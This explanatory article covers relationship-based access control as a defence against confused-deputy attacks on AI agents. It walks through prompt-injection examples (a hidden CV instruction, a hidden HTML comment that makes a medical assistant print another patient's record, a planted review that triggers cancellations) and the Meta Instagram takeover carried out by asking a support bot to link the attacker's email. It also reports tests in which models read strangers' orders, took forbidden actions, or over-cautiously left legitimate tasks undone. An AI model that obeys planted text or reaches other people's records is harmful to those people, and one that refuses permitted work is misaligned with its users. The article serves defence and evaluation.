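# Relationship-based access control against confused-deputy attacks on AI agents

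## How an agent becomes a confused deputy, and what a relationship check does

Under relationship-based access control (ReBAC), a program allows an action only if a recorded relationship connects the person requesting it to the specific thing it would affect. For example, Ana may cancel order 17 because a database records that she owns it.

Relationship-based access control has become relevant to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and calls tools that read or change data. A company that puts an agent on its help desk must give it a credential, a key or token that other systems accept as proof of authority. Because the agent serves every customer, that credential often gives access to every customer's account. Anyone who can mislead the model can then try to use the credential to get into other people's accounts. Security engineers call a program in this position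 a confused deputy, and the problem is much older than language models.

### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of a loss at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler collected statistics in a file in the same directory, (SYSX)STAT. The staff gave the compiler a "home files license" so that it could write there, and this license let it write to any file in SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output.

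The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the file's name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse all files in SYSX, because some users may have legitimate access. Banning only (SYSX)BILL leaves the other sensitive files exposed and requires another code change whenever someone adds a sensitive file. The code was correct until the staff added the licence.

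Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler write debugging output under the user's authority alone, so a request to write it to (SYSX)BILL would fail. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the arrangement grew complicated. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file then cannot pass one to the compiler.

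A relationship check is closer to the hat switch than to a capability. The deputy keeps its broad credential, and separate code tests each request against the rights of the person behind it. The check has the same weakness as the hat switch, because somebody has to make sure that every request is made under the right authority.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces a confused-deputy attack to four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege because of that request. None of these conditions requires a bug in the deputy.

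### The same failure in an agent

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens when the deputy contains a language model. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent, and the read-only restriction on the task is lost in the handoff. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The final service can authenticate the caller, but it cannot detect that the instruction came from an email and not from the user.

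Prompt injection is text, often inside a document, ticket or tool result, that a model follows as if it were an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it for interview. A database engine treats instructions and data differently, so programmers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He advises assuming that an attacker can get the agent to use its tools, and limiting those tools with safeguards that do not depend on a model.

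Practitioners also worry about prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it ranked first for the third year running in a widely used risk list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, published in August 2026, despite relatively few recorded incidents.

### Two usages and two attackers

Writers on AI agents use "confused deputy" in two senses, and whether a claim about what access control can stop is true may depend on which one the writer means.

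In the narrow usage, the person giving the orders lacks permission for a resource that the agent can reach. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write this as a condition on a set *R* of permissions, where a pair (*a*, *b*) in *R* means that *a* may access *b*:

(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*

Here the user is the authenticated person who started the task. In one example, an employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee can't access the personnel database, but the agent can, and it answers using its own permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to requests between agents, where an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it. The paper adds that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

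The broad usage covers any misuse of authority caused by an attacker's text. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, define the confused deputy as an agent steered by injected content towards the attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Surapani and colleagues also treat prompt injection as a variant of the problem.

If a planted email leads an agent to delete its own user's calendar, the agent is a confused deputy in the broad sense. The case does not meet the narrow condition, because the user is allowed to delete that calendar. Siu and colleagues would class it as indirect prompt injection, which they define as a case where the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's task. They require both conditions so that a recipe site's instruction to bake at 350°F does not count as an attack.

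A relationship check tests whether the user may access the target, which is the first half of the narrow condition. It therefore addresses the narrow problem directly but only part of the broad one.

The attackers differ too. Surapani and colleagues include both of the following in their threat model.

The requester is the person or organisation the agent is acting for in the current task. In one kind of attack, a dishonest requester logs in under his own name and asks for someone else's resource. Because the requester is the attacker, checking the requester's rights also checks the attacker's. If the check works, the agent gives him access only to what his own account could already reach.

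A third party, by contrast, attacks indirectly, by leaving instructions in a review, a support ticket or an email that the agent reads while serving an honest requester. The relationship check then tests the requester's rights. It stops the attacker from exceeding those rights, but he can use any of them, and they may give him far more access than an account of his own would.

The formal condition has no term for the attacker. It holds whether a third party's text causes Ana's agent to access Ben's order or Ana asks for the order herself. A relationship check therefore refuses actions based on whose resource is involved, regardless of who wrote the instruction. It refuses cross-account actions, which read or change a resource in an account that the requester has no right to use. Same-account harms, which are harmful actions on resources the requester is allowed to use, are not refused.

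David C relays a stricter idea from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it processes. An agent that had just read a stranger's email could then no longer use Ana's rights. This would also deal with the third party, but the agent could not act on a stranger's email even when Ana wants it to.

### Tuples, derived relations and checks

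A ReBAC system stores its facts as relationship tuples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ana is owner of order 17". *Identity and Access Management for the Computing Continuum* (2025) gives the general form of the query over them: "Does subject U have relation R with object O?" This query is the relationship check, and code outside the model answers it with yes or no. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) states it as membership in a set:

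Check(*u*, *ℓ*, *o*) is true exactly when *u* ∈ Users(*o*, *ℓ*)

where Users(*o*, *ℓ*) is the set of all subjects that have relation *ℓ* to object *o*. If no tuple or rule puts *u* in that set, the answer is no.

Some relations follow from others, so not every fact needs its own tuple. OpenFGA, an open-source engine modeled on Google's Zanzibar, combines the tuples with a short authorization model that defines the relations and how one follows from another. In a sample model from OpenFGA, every editor of a document is also a viewer, and if a team is a viewer, so is each of its members. OpenFGA calls a relationship direct when a tuple for it exists, and implied when the engine derives it through another object.

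Derived relations save a lot of record-keeping, but they also make mistakes more harmful. In the smart-home example in *Identity and Access Management for the Computing Continuum*, a person with write access to the home gets write access to each light and security camera in it. One tuple that mistakenly grants someone write access to the home would give them write access to all of those devices.

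### One tool call under three access models

Suppose Ana is the requester and the agent calls a tool to cancel order 52, which is Ben's.

Role-based access control (RBAC) allows or denies a request based on the subject's role. The agent has the role "support agent", which may cancel orders, so the call goes through. Checking Ana's role instead does not help much, because if customers may cancel orders, so may Ana, and her role doesn't specify which ones. Surapani and colleagues make the same criticism of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions they say should depend on the user, the customer relationship and the state of the ticket.

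Attribute-based access control (ABAC) evaluates properties of the subject, the object, the action and the circumstances. A rule that permits cancellation of unshipped orders under $200 would allow the call if Ben's order met those conditions. ABAC can refuse the call if someone writes a rule that requires the customer number on the order to match the requester's.

Under ReBAC the query is whether Ana has the owner relation to order 52. She does not, so the call fails.

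For plain ownership, checking a tuple works about as well as comparing customer numbers. The models also overlap in what they can express. *Overlaying Governance* notes that ReBAC can encode roles as groups and many attribute conditions as guarded relations. ReBAC is more useful when a right depends on several linked relationships, as when Ana may cancel an order because her employer placed it and she belongs to the purchasing team.

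Surapani and colleagues identify limits in both ABAC and ReBAC. An ABAC decision is only as reliable as its attributes, and if the model supplies them, the decision depends on the component it should control. ReBAC cannot express whether a sequence of steps stays within an approved purpose. They recommend combining access models.

### Enforcement points

A check has no effect until code acts on the answer. That code, called the enforcement point, intercepts a tool call and runs it only if the access decision is yes.

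A sentence in the agent's prompt that forbids touching other customers' orders does not count as a relationship check. Dantuluri and Sundi write that "If the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access." Surapani and colleagues value training models to rank some instructions above others as a first filter, since it lowers the rate of bad calls. But a model still complies only with some probability, and it leaves no audit evidence of a policy decision.

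Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put the code: beside the model, in the runtime that coordinates the agent's steps, in a wrapper around each tool, at the tool server or gateway, at the boundary of a sandbox, and inside the service that owns the data. Code close to the model has the most information about the task, but a call that takes another route can bypass it. Code close to the data is much harder to bypass, but it often receives only the credential holder's identity. This is a serious gap for a relationship check, because if the order service receives "support agent" and no mention of Ana, it has no subject to test.

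The source of a requester's identity matters as much as whether the agent receives it. *The confused deputy problem*, a page in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, describes a case that involves no language model. A company called Example Corp monitors cloud accounts for many customers, and each customer supplies the name of a role that Example Corp may use to enter the account. If a customer learns or guesses the name of another customer's role and supplies it as his own, Example Corp enters the other customer's account on his behalf.

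To prevent this, Example Corp generates an identifier for each customer that no customer can alter. Your account accepts only requests that carry your identifier, 12345, so requests that Example Corp makes for the other customer fail because they carry 67890. The equivalent for an agent is to have ordinary code take the requester's identity from the login session and attach it to the call. If the model fills in the requester's name instead, injected text can make it give someone else's.

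### An invented example: a shop with a million orders

The following shop and all its figures are invented. A support agent holds a credential that can cancel any of the shop's 1,000,000 orders. It is serving Ana, who owns four of them: 17, 203, 4410 and 88152. Ben owns order 52. In OpenFGA's notation the policy is short:

```
model
  schema 1.1

type agent

type customer
  relations
    define delegate: [agent]

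type order
  relations
    define owner: [customer]
    define can_cancel: owner
```

The last line makes can_cancel a derived relation: whoever owns an order may cancel it. The stored tuples include these:

```
customer:ana    owner     order:17
customer:ana    owner     order:203
customer:ana    owner     order:4410
customer:ana    owner     order:88152
customer:ben    owner     order:52
agent:support   delegate  customer:ana
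```

The enforcement point runs a cancellation only if two conditions hold. The requester may change this object, and the agent may act for this requester. For requester *r*, agent *a* and order *o*, that is:

Check(*r*, can_cancel, *o*) and Check(*a*, delegate, *r*)

Ana asks the agent to cancel order 17. The engine replaces can_cancel with owner, finds the tuple that links Ana to order 17, and returns yes. It also finds the tuple that makes the support agent her delegate, so the tool runs. If the agent then tries to cancel order 52 in the same session, the engine returns no because the only owner tuple for that order has Ben as its subject. The order isn't cancelled, whether the request came from Ana or from text written by a stranger.

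The delegate condition prevents an agent from acting for a user who hasn't authorized it. Say the shop also runs an advertising agent that can reach the same cancellation tool. With only the ownership condition, that agent could cancel Ana's orders in her name, although she never authorized it to. Shops that adopt a relationship engine have to add the delegate condition themselves. According to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), these engines descend from a design for human users and don't natively handle one agent acting on behalf of another.

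| Agent | Call during Ana's session | May Ana cancel the order? | May the agent act for Ana? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Order 17, at Ana's request | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| Support | Order 52, which is Ben's | No | Yes | Refused |
| Advertising | Order 17 | Yes | No | Refused |
| Support | Order 17, because of planted text | Yes | Yes | Runs |

The blast radius is the set of resources that a misled agent can affect before something outside the model stops it. During Ana's session, the check reduces it from 1,000,000 orders to four, but only if every route to cancellation passes through the enforcement point and the tuples are correct.

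Dantuluri and Sundi report a comparable drop from a simulation with 8,100 possible actions. Across 2,000 randomised scenarios, a compromised agent with an unrestricted credential could reach all 8,100, while one behind their authorization broker could reach 1.5 on average. They work for a company that sells this kind of control, and their broker uses tokens that narrow at each handover rather than relationship tuples. The 1.5 average also equals the size of the task each agent received, so it mostly reflects how they designed the scenarios. Their more useful observation is that an agent's reach grows with the size of the system only when its credential is unrestricted.

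In the shop, the orders an agent can reach under the relationship check depend on who makes the request. If the requester is a wholesaler with 30,000 orders, an attack could affect all 30,000. If a supervisor has a relation to every order, the check doesn't restrict which orders the agent can reach while working for her.

The rule does not catch the case in the last row of the table. Ana asks the agent to summarise the reviews of a kettle. One review contains an instruction to cancel order 17, and the model follows it. Ana owns order 17 and the support agent is her delegate, so both conditions hold and the shop cancels an order that she wanted. The inputs to the check (requester, agent, order) are identical to those in the first row, where she asked for the cancellation. Any change to the ownership tuples that blocked this call would also stop Ana from cancelling her own order through the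 agent.

Over time, one piece of text can affect more than four orders. Suppose the review tells the agent to cancel everything the current customer has on order. If 5,000 customers with four orders each ask about the same kettle while the review is up, as many as 20,000 orders are exposed, because the check would approve each cancellation.

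## The Instagram account takeovers through Meta's AI support assistant, 2026

The shop in the invented example can tell Ana from Ben because customers log in before they talk to the agent, but account recovery is for people who can't log in. In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords.

### What the attackers asked for

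Meta announced its AI support assistant in December 2025. The assistant could take reports of scams, explain why Meta had removed a post and reset passwords, according to MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026). In March 2026 Meta said it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the recovery tool High Touch Support. Locked-out users could ask the tool to send a password reset link to their email address.

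Attackers shared their method in videos on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes one from a group of pro-Iranian hackers. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the target's home town. He requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and told it to link the account to a new email address. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes the request from one video: "Just link my new email address. This is my username", followed by the target's username and the attacker's address. The assistant emailed a code to that address. When the attacker typed the code into the chat, a button for resetting the password appeared.

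Other evidence supports the hackers' videos, which matters because hackers have reasons to exaggerate. TechCrunch confirmed that an attacker-controlled mailbox received a reset code, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* (2026). Meta also admits that its system sent reset links to addresses not connected to the account. The hijacked accounts included the dormant Obama White House account and those of the retailer Sephora and the senior enlisted member of the US Space Force.

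### Dates, counts and two-factor authentication

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later. Attackers may have known of the flaw earlier, as Telegram users had discussed it since March, according to a 404 Media report cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). The end date is also uncertain. Meta said on 1 June that it had fixed the problem, but the next day more users reported losing their accounts and hackers claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). The users' reports don't prove that the flaw was still open, since people may notice a takeover days after it happens.

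The Maine filing lists 20,225 people affected. Meta explains its counting method in the Nebraska letter, which concerns 37 users in that state. It counts a user if someone reset the password through the tool, the account did not have two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person probably got in. Meta calls the result an upper bound because some of the people who got in may have been the real owners. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) reports that Meta applies the same caveat to the full 20,225. Some coverage treats the figure as a minimum instead, such as Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), which reports "at least" 20,225 people.

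Isaac and Tan (2026) report a higher number, roughly 34,000 affected accounts, in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, a New York Times article based on internal Meta documents. Attackers breached 20,000 of these, which matches the filing, and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Isaac and Tan don't define "affected". The other 14,000 or so may be accounts where an attacker reset the password but could not log in. This would fit Meta's counting rule, but it is only an inference. If it is right, the larger number better measures the access-control failure, because resetting a stranger's password is a cross-account action even if the attacker can't log in.

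Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent by text message. According to Meta, an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The hackers behind the Telegram video also said their method failed on accounts with a second factor. Some security researchers disagreed at the time. Dawn.fi's *Yli 20 000 Instagram-tiliä kaapattiin Metan tekoälyllä* (2026) reports that one of them, former Meta employee Jane Wong, said she lost her own account with multi-factor authentication on.

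Wong's claim affects the total because Meta's count excludes every account with two-factor authentication, so 20,225 is an upper bound only if the second factor always worked. Meta's version is more likely, since the attackers confirmed it even though it made their method look weaker, but it doesn't explain her case.

### A failed check or prompt injection

Meta's letter says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blames a bug "in a separate code path" that prevented the system from properly verifying that the email address supplied by the requester matched the one on the account. Instead of rejecting an unfamiliar address, as it should have, the system sent the reset link there. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told the New York Times that some "internal back-end checks" had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

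Others blamed the model. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) cites experts who classify the attack as prompt injection. Willison (2026) thinks it hardly qualifies. He faults Meta for giving a support bot the power to complete an account takeover in one step. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift makes a similar criticism in the Reuters article: "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls."

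The published evidence favours Willison and Westnedge. The attacker made the request himself, asking for a service that the tool existed to provide and lying about whose account it was. The request in the video contains no hidden instruction and doesn't tell the model to ignore its rules, and no third party planted text for the assistant to read. This is a confused deputy in the narrow sense, since the assistant could reset a password that the requester had no right to change. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher interviewed by Krebs on Security, compares such attacks to tricking human support staff. A human clerk whose software accepted any address could have made the same mistake.

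This diagnosis points to having code behind the model compare the two addresses, a check that the wording of a request can't affect. Training the model to be more suspicious would instead lead attackers to look for more convincing wording.

Meta's defence has some merit, because a language model should not decide whether an address belongs to an account. A model that passes on any address it receives may be working correctly if later code checks the address. But Meta designed and released the whole system, including the code that acted on the model's requests. Its statements also do not make clear whether the check existed but malfunctioned, or protected other recovery routes but was missing from this one.

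### The missing check as a relation

The comparison Meta describes is a relationship check with an email address as its subject. For an address *e* and an account *a*, it is:

Check(*e*, verified_contact, *a*)

Suppose that Ana has an Instagram account with one address on file. The names and addresses here are invented.

```
email:ana@example.com   verified_contact   account:ana
```

An attacker asks the assistant to recover Ana's account and gives his own email address, thief@example.net. Without the check, the tool sends a code there, he reads it back, and the tool lets him choose a new password. Reading back the code proves only that he controls the mailbox, not that the mailbox has any connection to Ana's account.

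With the check, the enforcement point looks for a tuple that connects thief@example.net to the account, finds none, and refuses before the tool sends anything. He could try again with Ana's address. The check would then pass, but the code would go to Ana. A reset by email therefore needs two conditions, for a requester *r*:

Check(*e*, verified_contact, *a*) and Controls(*r*, *e*)

The first depends on a stored record. Controls(*r*, *e*) is true if the requester can return a code that the system has just sent to *e*.

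| Requester | Address supplied | Verified contact of Ana's account? | Can the requester return the code? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | His own | No | No code sent | Refused |
| Attacker | Ana's address on file | Yes | No | No reset |
| Ana | Her address on file | Yes | Yes | Reset |
| Ana | A new address, because she has lost the old one | No | No code sent | Refused |

In the videos, the attacker asks the assistant to link a new address to the account and only then resets the password. Meta's letter does not mention linking. If linking an address stores it as a verified contact, a check at the reset will find the new tuple and approve the attacker's request. The enforcement point must therefore protect linking as well, for instance by requiring a code sent to an address already on file. Meta promises to verify addresses "against existing account information" before any reset,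 but that will work only if an address added earlier in the same chat doesn't count as existing.

With the check, an attacker can complete a reset only if he already controls a mailbox on file for the account, rather than being able to request one for any account whose username he knows. Someone who has broken into Ana's email can still take her Instagram account, because he satisfies both conditions.

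### Recovery before there is a requester to check

When a user has logged in, ordinary code can pass that identity to the relationship check. In recovery there is no login session. The system has a stranger and a username, and usernames are public. Siu and colleagues' formal condition starts from an authenticated user, and here nobody has authenticated.

Using the claimed identity as the subject would defeat the check. If an attacker claims to be Ana and the system accepts the claim, the query becomes whether Ana may reset the password of Ana's account. The answer would be yes for any account on Instagram. The system has to connect the person to the account before it can check what the person may do. The version above uses the email address in place of the missing identity. That check is safe to run for a stranger because the code goes only to an address the owner has already verified.

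Other evidence, such as location, is easier to fake. The assistant reportedly relied on the account holder's physical location, so attackers used a VPN to match it. Engadget quotes a December post in which Meta promoted its ability to recognise a user's familiar devices and locations. A familiar location may make a claim to an account more plausible, but many other people in the same town would match it too.

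A strict email check can also lock out the honest user in the last row of the table. People lose access to old mailboxes. According to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security, relinking a lost email address was one of the jobs Meta gave the assistant, and recovering a valuable account through Instagram's ticket system can take weeks. If a thief has already replaced the address on file, the thief will pass the check and the owner will fail it.

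These users need another route with different evidence, such as an identity document or a device they used before the takeover. That route also needs protection, since attackers will try it once the email route is closed. Meta also has a reason to keep recovery easy. It told the New York Times that its automated support agents had increased by 30% the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts in the previous year. It did not say how many of them used an address that was not on file.

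### Meta's fixes

Meta says that on 31 May, the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the tool, removed the vulnerable code path from production and cancelled every reset link the path had generated. It then put all potentially affected accounts behind a mandatory security checkpoint and told their owners to reset their passwords through verified channels. According to the Maine filing, Meta notified users on 19 June. Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

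The internal documents that Isaac and Tan describe suggest a more limited shutdown. In them, staff agreed "to leave all products on and to pause one ongoing experiment", a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. The other ways into the assistant stayed open. This is consistent with Meta's letter if the paused chat was the only route to the faulty code. Otherwise, pausing it would not have been enough.

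Neither Meta nor a regulator appears to have published a fuller technical account since June, so the explanation of the cause still comes mainly from Meta, which had an interest in clearing its AI product. But Meta admitted that its system did not properly verify the address, and the attackers' videos show the system accepting an address it should have refused.

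## Tests in which agents are asked for other people's records

Meta's assistant could reset a stranger's password because no code behind it properly compared two email addresses. A company might omit such code and rely on the model to notice when a customer asks for somebody else's account. Developers and researchers have tested this, mostly in 2026, by giving agents broad access and then asking them for things the requester had no right to.

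### Lookups and cancellations in a fake shop

Verdict is a package for Laravel, a web application framework, that puts permission checks between an AI agent and the application's code. *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At*, an August 2026 article from the web development agency Pixelworx, describes a test that Verdict's developer, who publishes as fissible, ran in a fake shop. He gave an agent tools to look up and cancel orders, then asked it in ordinary language to look up a stranger's order and to cancel one. He put both requests to three models, with and without an ownership check in the tools.

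Without the check, the most advanced of the three models refused every cancellation but completed every lookup. According to the title of the developer's own write-up, which Pixelworx links to, that model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, read the other customer's order 100 times out of 100. A smaller open-weight model leaked the order less consistently. With the check in place, none of the three models leaked anything in any attack, and customers could still ask about their own orders.

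If the runs were independent, a model that leaked less than 97% of the time would leak in all 100 runs in fewer than one experiment in twenty. But the result covers only one kind of request in one small shop, and it comes from a developer testing his own product.

The result of zero with the check depends much less on the number of trials, because it follows from how the code looks up orders. The documentation for fissible's *verdict* recommends that a lookup tool search only the logged-in customer's orders. An order number from another account then matches nothing, regardless of why the model supplied it. This restricted search takes the place of an owner tuple. The guarantee fails if a developer adds a tool that doesn't go through Verdict, which fissible lists as a limitation.

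Readers can run a version of the shop with fissible's *verdict-storefront*. A customer called Alice signs in and asks for Bruno's order, ORD-2001, but the tool finds no such order among hers. On another page, injected text gets the model to propose a refund on ORD-2002, and the code denies the refund.

The most instructive case is a search for every order containing a particular desk lamp, which Alice and Bruno have both bought. The request doesn't name anyone's order, so there is nothing to refuse. The code limits the search to Alice's orders before it applies the model's filter, so it returns only her order. In the recorded run, the model then wrongly described that order as Bruno's, although it had received none of Bruno's data. By default the application replays recorded model proposals, so it shows how the code handles a bad proposal, not how often models make one.

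### Why reads and changes need different safeguards

Sonnet 5 treated the cancellation and the lookup differently, although the order belonged to a stranger both times. If it had decided by ownership, it would have refused both. Pixelworx suggests that a cancellation looks like something worth refusing, while a lookup looks like normal use of the tool. The test can't confirm that explanation, but the results fit it. A test of only destructive requests would have given this model a perfect score, but if the explanation is right, refused cancellations are poor evidence that the model protects accounts.

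Once another person's record is in the model's context, the model can repeat it in a reply, and that disclosure cannot be undone. Asking the customer to confirm the lookup does not help, because a dishonest customer will confirm it. Code therefore has to remove other people's records before they reach the model.

A change allows more time to step in than a lookup does, between the model's proposal and its execution. Code can then check ownership, reload the record in case it has changed, ask a person for approval and limit how many refunds one customer gets. Staff can sometimes reverse the change afterwards. fissible offers most of these controls for refunds and notes that a read-only lookup doesn't need all of them.

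An ownership check doesn't stop planted text from picking one of the customer's own orders, so fissible advises developers to rely on human approval for consequential actions. The application can also choose the order itself. If Ana opened a support conversation about order 203, ordinary code can pass 203 to the refund tool and ignore any number the model supplies. Text in a product review then can't redirect the refund to order 17, even though Ana owns that one too. This works only when the application knows which order the conversation is about.

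### A stricter prompt for a medical assistant

Adding a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, is not enough to fix a carelessly designed tool. The security firm Quarkslab built a medical assistant to show this. John Doe, patient 1, logs in and chats with an agent that has a tool for retrieving medical histories. The tool accepts any patient number and returns the matching record.

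In the first version, the system prompt described only the assistant's job and its tool. John asked for another patient's history by number and got it. After Quarkslab added one sentence telling the model that it could access only the logged-in patient's records, the same request failed.

The tool had not changed, however. The testers next sent the assistant an HTML file that appeared to describe a diabetes study. In a comment that a browser would not display, they instructed the model to retrieve and print patient 2's full history, saying the study required it. The model did so despite the stricter prompt.

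The repair added a few lines of code to the tool to compare the requested patient number with the one in the login session. Quarkslab tested it with the hidden comment and the original, weak prompt, and the tool denied the request, which shows that the code stopped the attack without help from the prompt. An even shorter version of the tool takes no patient number and always fetches the record of whoever is logged in. That version wouldn't work for a doctor, who has to choose among many patients. A doctor's tool would need to check a relation, such as whether the doctor is treating the requested patient.

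This attack used injected text but involved no third party. The person logged in as John Doe sent the file himself, so the injection was a dishonest requester's more effective way of making his own request. If a stranger had planted the file, patient 2's record would have appeared on John's screen, and the stranger would have needed another way to obtain it. The session check refuses the lookup in both cases.

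Quarkslab used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, and reports no repeated trials. A current model might well ignore such a crude comment. The demonstration still shows that a prompt can block one wording of a request without changing the underlying access. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common agent frameworks also confuse giving an agent a tool with authorizing what the agent does with it, including when the agent can make payments and reads untrusted text.

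### A ticket agent that serves several companies

Data can reach the wrong customer even without an attacker. Conffab's *Are Your AI Agents Secure?*, a recorded conference talk, includes a demonstration by Daizen Ikehara of Auth0, which sells login and authorization software. He shows two versions of a support agent side by side, one without safeguards and one with OpenFGA, the relationship engine described earlier. The agent serves several tenants (customer organisations that share one system).

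Ikehara logs in as an employee of one company and asks for all the tickets that need attention. The unprotected agent lists another company's tickets along with his company's. His request involves no deception, since an employee would naturally say "all" to mean all of his own company's tickets. The protected agent receives only the tickets that the relationships allow, so the model has no tickets from the other company to leak.

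Ikehara then asks both agents to delete a ticket. The unprotected agent deletes it. For the protected agent, the code checks with OpenFGA whether the agent may delete the ticket, and OpenFGA denies permission. Ikehara remarks that a user acting directly could have deleted it.

If the subject of the query were a single agent that serves every company, that agent would have a relation to every company's tickets, and the check would approve access to all of them. One of Ikehara's slides instead uses the subject agent:alice, which ties the agent's rights to one person.

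The last request is for a $3,500 refund. The unprotected agent pays it, while the protected one waits for a manager's approval because the amount is over $100. This rule doesn't depend on relationships. Ikehara warns that people soon stop reading approval requests, and says he stops caring after about five.

This was a prepared video from a company with a product to promote. It contains no repeated trials and no attempts to defeat the check, so it shows how a team can connect the parts but not how well they work.

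### Whether the model knows who has permission

The fake shop test doesn't show whether Sonnet 5 ignored that the order belonged to somebody else or had no way of knowing. Better training might help with the first problem but not the second.

*SudoBench*, a benchmark presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm with a fixed list of who may access what. Both scenarios in a pair use the same prompt, but the authorization context is reversed, so the model should comply in one and refuse in the other. The model passes a pair only if it gets both right.

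The scenarios cover both kinds of attacker and fall into three classes. In the first, the requester may or may not have permission, which is the narrow confused-deputy problem. The second concerns whether the source of injected text has the authority to give instructions. The third combines the two.

When ten leading models received no authorization context, every one of them passed fewer than 16% of the pairs. This sounds like terrible judgement, but no model could have done well. If the two scenarios look the same to a model, it has the same probability *p* of complying in each. Its chance of complying in the right one and refusing in the other is then:

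*p*(1 − *p*) ≤ 1/4

A model that always complies or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random passes a quarter of the pairs on average. The low scores therefore reflect missing information, and *SudoBench* criticises current agent software for not supplying it.

Once the models knew the permissions of the users and the sources, the best results rose to between 67% and 73%. This large improvement suggests that it is worth telling an agent who is logged in and what they may do. The models still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong, and a joint score can't show whether they did something forbidden or turned away somebody with permission.

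### Wrong approvals and lost work

Zhao and Lin (2026) report the two errors separately in *DEPUTYBENCH*. They built fictional companies with working mail, finance, identity and customer systems, and gave agents ordinary business requests. In each company they removed one enforcement check, so that a forbidden action would succeed if the agent attempted it. The agent could look up the records and policies that determined whether the requester had permission.

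Each forbidden task is paired with a legitimate one. In one family of tasks, the requested object belongs to somebody else in the forbidden version, and in the legitimate version it belongs to the requester or a recorded transfer gives them access. In another family, callers claim to be the account holder, sometimes falsely, much as at Meta. The central problem throughout is a requester who lacks permission, knowingly or not, rather than a stranger's hidden instructions.

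Zhao and Lin ran 12 models three times on 375 tasks. These are the results for six of the models and for all 12 together:

| Model | Took the forbidden action | Did not complete the legitimate task | Got both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 0.9% | 11.6% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 4 | 1.8% | 5.8% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.7% | 7.3% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2% | 4.3% | 90.1% |
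| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 37.3% | 9.4% | 56.3% |
| All 12 models | 12.0% | 9.6% | 79.1% |

The strongest models did far better in the fictional companies than the fake shop results suggest. Sonnet 5.5 took the forbidden action in about one run in 16, while an earlier version leaked the order every time in the fake shop. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison. One difference is that the agents in the fictional companies could find out who had permission.

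The two OpenAI models took the fewest forbidden actions but left more legitimate work undone than the Google and Anthropic models. Excessive caution explains only some of that unfinished work. Zhao and Lin's reviewers examined 53 failures on legitimate tasks in an earlier version and attributed 35 to faults in the tasks and 15 to over-caution. Zhao and Lin repaired the faulty tasks before the main runs.

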